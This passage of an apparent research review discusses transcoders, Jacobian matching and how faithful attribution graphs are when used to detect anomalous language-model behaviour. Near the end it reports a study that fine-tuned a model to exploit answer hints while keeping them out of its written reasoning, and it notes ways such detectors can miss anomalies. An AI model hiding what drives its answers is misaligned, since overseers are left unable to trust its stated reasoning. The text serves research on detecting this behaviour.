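Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. In this example the squared difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing full Jacobians during training would take too much compute, so Olah multiplies the difference by a random vector $v$ and takes the squared length of the result. If each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, the squared length is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, averaging 6.

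In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorized feature but left some of the ordinary features slightly distorted. Olah also notes that a transcoder could add barely active features with large weights, which would correct the Jacobian without correcting the mechanism. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains traces of those other features, which a good transcoder should leave out.

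Olah describes this work as very preliminary. The note tests Jacobian matching only on the toy problem and uses Jacobians to train a transcoder, not to detect anomalous inputs.

### Transcoders of real language models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the mismatch in language models. It treated each Jacobian as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between the transcoder's and the MLP's. The similarity was only about 0.3 for a transcoder of layer 22 in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.58 for the matrices in the toy example. Other layers were similar to layer 22.

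Nearly all of that agreement came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features had a cosine of about 0.05 with the MLP, and most of them did not reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did. Some of the gap may be the harmless blurring that Olah describes, and the measurement covers only small changes to the input. Still, a graph built from neurons would be a sensible alternative for a detector.

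Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues use, can also fail by skipping steps, because each feature can write to all later layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a small network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)". Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer, because it had learned a lookup table from inputs to answers. Training favors this shortcut because the usual penalty barely increases when a feature writes to more layers, but increases a lot when a second feature activates.

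Agreement on outputs can't establish that an attribution graph is faithful. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the two models used the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues test faithfulness by perturbing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. The effects generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

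### What an unfaithful graph does to a detector

An unfaithful graph can cause false alarms. In Olah's example, a graph for $p$ would show one feature driving three outputs, while a graph for an ordinary input would show each number driving its own output. A detector would flag $p$ as answered from memory, although the model did nothing unusual. An unfaithful graph can also cause a detector to miss real anomalies. If a model used two steps on some inputs and a lookup table on others, a transcoder that had learned only the lookup table would give both the same kind of graph.

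However, detection requires less accuracy than explanation. As with attribution patching, errors can harm detection only if they vary between inputs, and such errors may be common. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym often changed many of the most active features in transcoders and sparse autoencoders, although GPT-2's predicted next token also changed for 21% of these replacements.

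In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without. To detect this behavior, they applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model and looked for places where the transcoders failed to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. The method requires the original model but no examples of bad behavior.

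The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, so the method located where training had changed the model. It could not distinguish hint use from harmless changes in answer format, because the hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth of the total change. Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar the activations are, as the autoencoder baseline did in Keenan and colleagues' tests, so even this detector doesn't directly compare how the output depends on those activations.
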